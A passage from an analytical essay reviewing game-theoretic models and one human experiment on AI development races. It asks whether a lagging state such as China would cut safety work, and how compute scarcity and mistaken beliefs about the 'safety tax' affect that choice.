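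Roussel and colleagues call one possible outcome "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Their formulas show how much the laggard's choice depends on the speed it gains by racing. Suppose the winner takes everything and racing multiplies the laggard's odds by 4.5, raising its chance of winning from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. The laggard would then join the leader's pause only if the harm from a catastrophe were more than 3.9 times the value of winning. If racing raised its chance only to 6 per cent, the laggard would pause once the harm exceeded 0.11 times that value.

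The paper compares racing with a complete halt, so a large gain is reasonable in its model. It would be a mistake to assume the same gain for a state that would develop AI either way and is only deciding whether to drop its safety work. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues model two developers who start at the same point and race through a fixed number of steps. A careful developer takes one step per round, while a careless one takes 1.5 in the main examples but may lose everything in a setback. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the model gives two thresholds.

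If both developers are careless, they finish 1.5 times as fast, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round unless it has a setback. Carelessness is better for the pair if the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, because 1.5 × (1 − risk) is then more than 1.

Each developer's own incentives favour carelessness up to a much higher risk. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, while a careful developer wins half and nothing. If developers are equally likely to meet either kind of rival, a careless one wins three times as much on average as a careful one, and 1.5 times as fast. Carelessness therefore spreads as long as 4.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which holds up to a setback risk of 78 per cent.

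Dropping a 5 per cent safety share speeds up research by about 5 per cent rather than 50 per cent. At a speed of 1.05, the first threshold falls from 33 to 5 per cent, so the pair would nearly always do better by being careful. The second falls only from 78 to 68 per cent, because developers who start level can win the whole prize with any speed advantage, however small.

Suppose the leader has 100 steps to go and the laggard has 133, which corresponds to a six-month lag on an 18-month path. At 1.5 steps per round, a careless laggard finishes in 89 rounds and wins, but at 1.05 it needs 127 rounds and loses. The winner therefore depends on the assumed speed gain, which the sceptic disputes.

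In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state will deploy a risky technology before it has learned how to reduce the risk. Their model holds the pace of research fixed, so cutting corners lets a state use the technology it has sooner but does not help it learn faster. Skipping a final round of tests has a similar effect in practice.

Stafford and colleagues find that a weak laggard does not gamble. It has little chance of success even if it deploys at once, so its Δ in the inequality is almost zero, and it waits unless it catches up. A laggard that is closer to the leader and very hostile to it does gamble, because its technology might work and losing would be almost as bad for it as a disaster. The paper measures hostility by this comparison, so a very hostile laggard has an L close to 0 and almost nothing to protect. If this laggard catches up, the shared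 danger falls, because better knowledge lets it achieve the same results more safely.

The model of Stafford and colleagues contradicts the view, shared by Roussel and colleagues, that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when competitors are closely matched. It is also the more worrying view when applied to China. A state six or seven months behind, with models that can already attack computer networks, may be close enough to gamble if its relations with the leader are bad enough. But the gamble would be to use its current systems early rather than to develop better ones sooner.

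### What dearer chips do to safety

A chip shortage could also change how a laggard divides the compute it has. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy compute and split it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one against. A and B measure how productive a developer is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

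If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and more compute makes the developer less safe, because safety work can't keep up with the growth in performance. More expensive compute then raises safety. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Halving all compute then raises the odds against disaster by 19 per cent if θ is 1.5, and lowers them by 16 per cent if θ is 0.5.

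Jensen and colleagues find that the same rule holds for two identical competing developers. The researchers could not solve the model exactly, so they tested this and their other claims on a computer for many combinations of values.

The rule doesn't settle the case of China, because export controls make compute more expensive for only one side. When developers are unequal, the effect depends on the size of the advantage. If compute is cheap enough for one developer, the other can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can be very safe. A smaller advantage can reduce safety. When θ is low, cheaper compute for the more productive developer widens the gap and leads the weaker one to take fewer precautions. When θ is high, helping the stronger developer is better for safety than helping the weaker one, but helping neither is better still. No one has measured θ for current AI systems.

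The model also assumes that each developer can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price, whereas export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can get at any price. A company short of chips might cut safety work to free up the few it has, or it might decide that it can't win by racing and become more careful, like the weak laggard in Stafford and colleagues' paper.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similarly mixed result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence closer, but they can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms are competing. Neither model supports a simple rule that a shortage of chips makes a developer reckless.

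### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

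Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent. The amount of risk people accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

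The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers decided on later, and it depends on the statistical model. In a simple model that includes both players' previous choices and their positions, players who are ahead make slightly more unsafe choices, though the result falls just short of significance. In the most detailed model, each step a player is behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only if both players chose safely in the previous round. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, being behind instead lowers the estimated odds of an unsafe choice.

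The design also made unsafe choices unusually attractive to someone who was behind. A setback could hurt only players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by being careless. Carelessness also let a player one step behind a careful opponent catch up in two rounds. If it had increased speed by only 5 per cent, catching up would have taken 20 rounds, and games lasted fewer than ten on average. The experiment therefore shows, at best, how people behave when cutting safety lets them catch up.

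A more robust result is that participants were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with the odds more than doubling in the simple models. If states behave the same way, the leader would respond to a laggard's cut in safety work by cutting its own. That would shrink Δ towards zero, where the inequality fails for any positive ρ. Online participants playing for small sums are a poor guide to governments, though, and unlike governments they could not negotiate, threaten sanctions or take years to decide.

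### Mistaken beliefs about the safety tax

A government decides whether to cut safety work based on how much it believes the cut would help. Suppose the laggard in the earlier example, with L at 0.5, believes that dropping safety work would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, when the real gain would be one. It would then accept an added risk of up to 8.7 per cent. If the real added risk were 5 per cent, it would expect its prospects to improve from 0.525 to 0.546, but in fact they would fall to about 0.504.

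Jensen and colleagues study a different mistaken belief, in which a developer may misjudge A, the amount of safety that a given amount of compute provides. A developer that overrates A thinks safety is easy and devotes too little compute to it. One that underrates A devotes more, because it thinks it needs more to avoid disaster. So believing that safety takes a lot of compute does not always lead to recklessness, but it does when a government thinks the resources saved by cutting safety would speed it up a great deal, as in the example above.

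Officials could easily make that mistake. American companies complain publicly about the delays that safety causes, and opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that rules will make the United States lose its lead. An official in a lagging state could reasonably conclude that a rival without such burdens would surge ahead. The race models could give the same impression to anyone who mistakes their assumed speeds for findings.

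Officials might not learn of the mistake from experience. Skipping tests shortens the published lag even if it doesn't speed up training, and they might take the shorter lag as proof that the policy works. The added danger would be hard to see because the developer would have skipped the tests that could reveal it.
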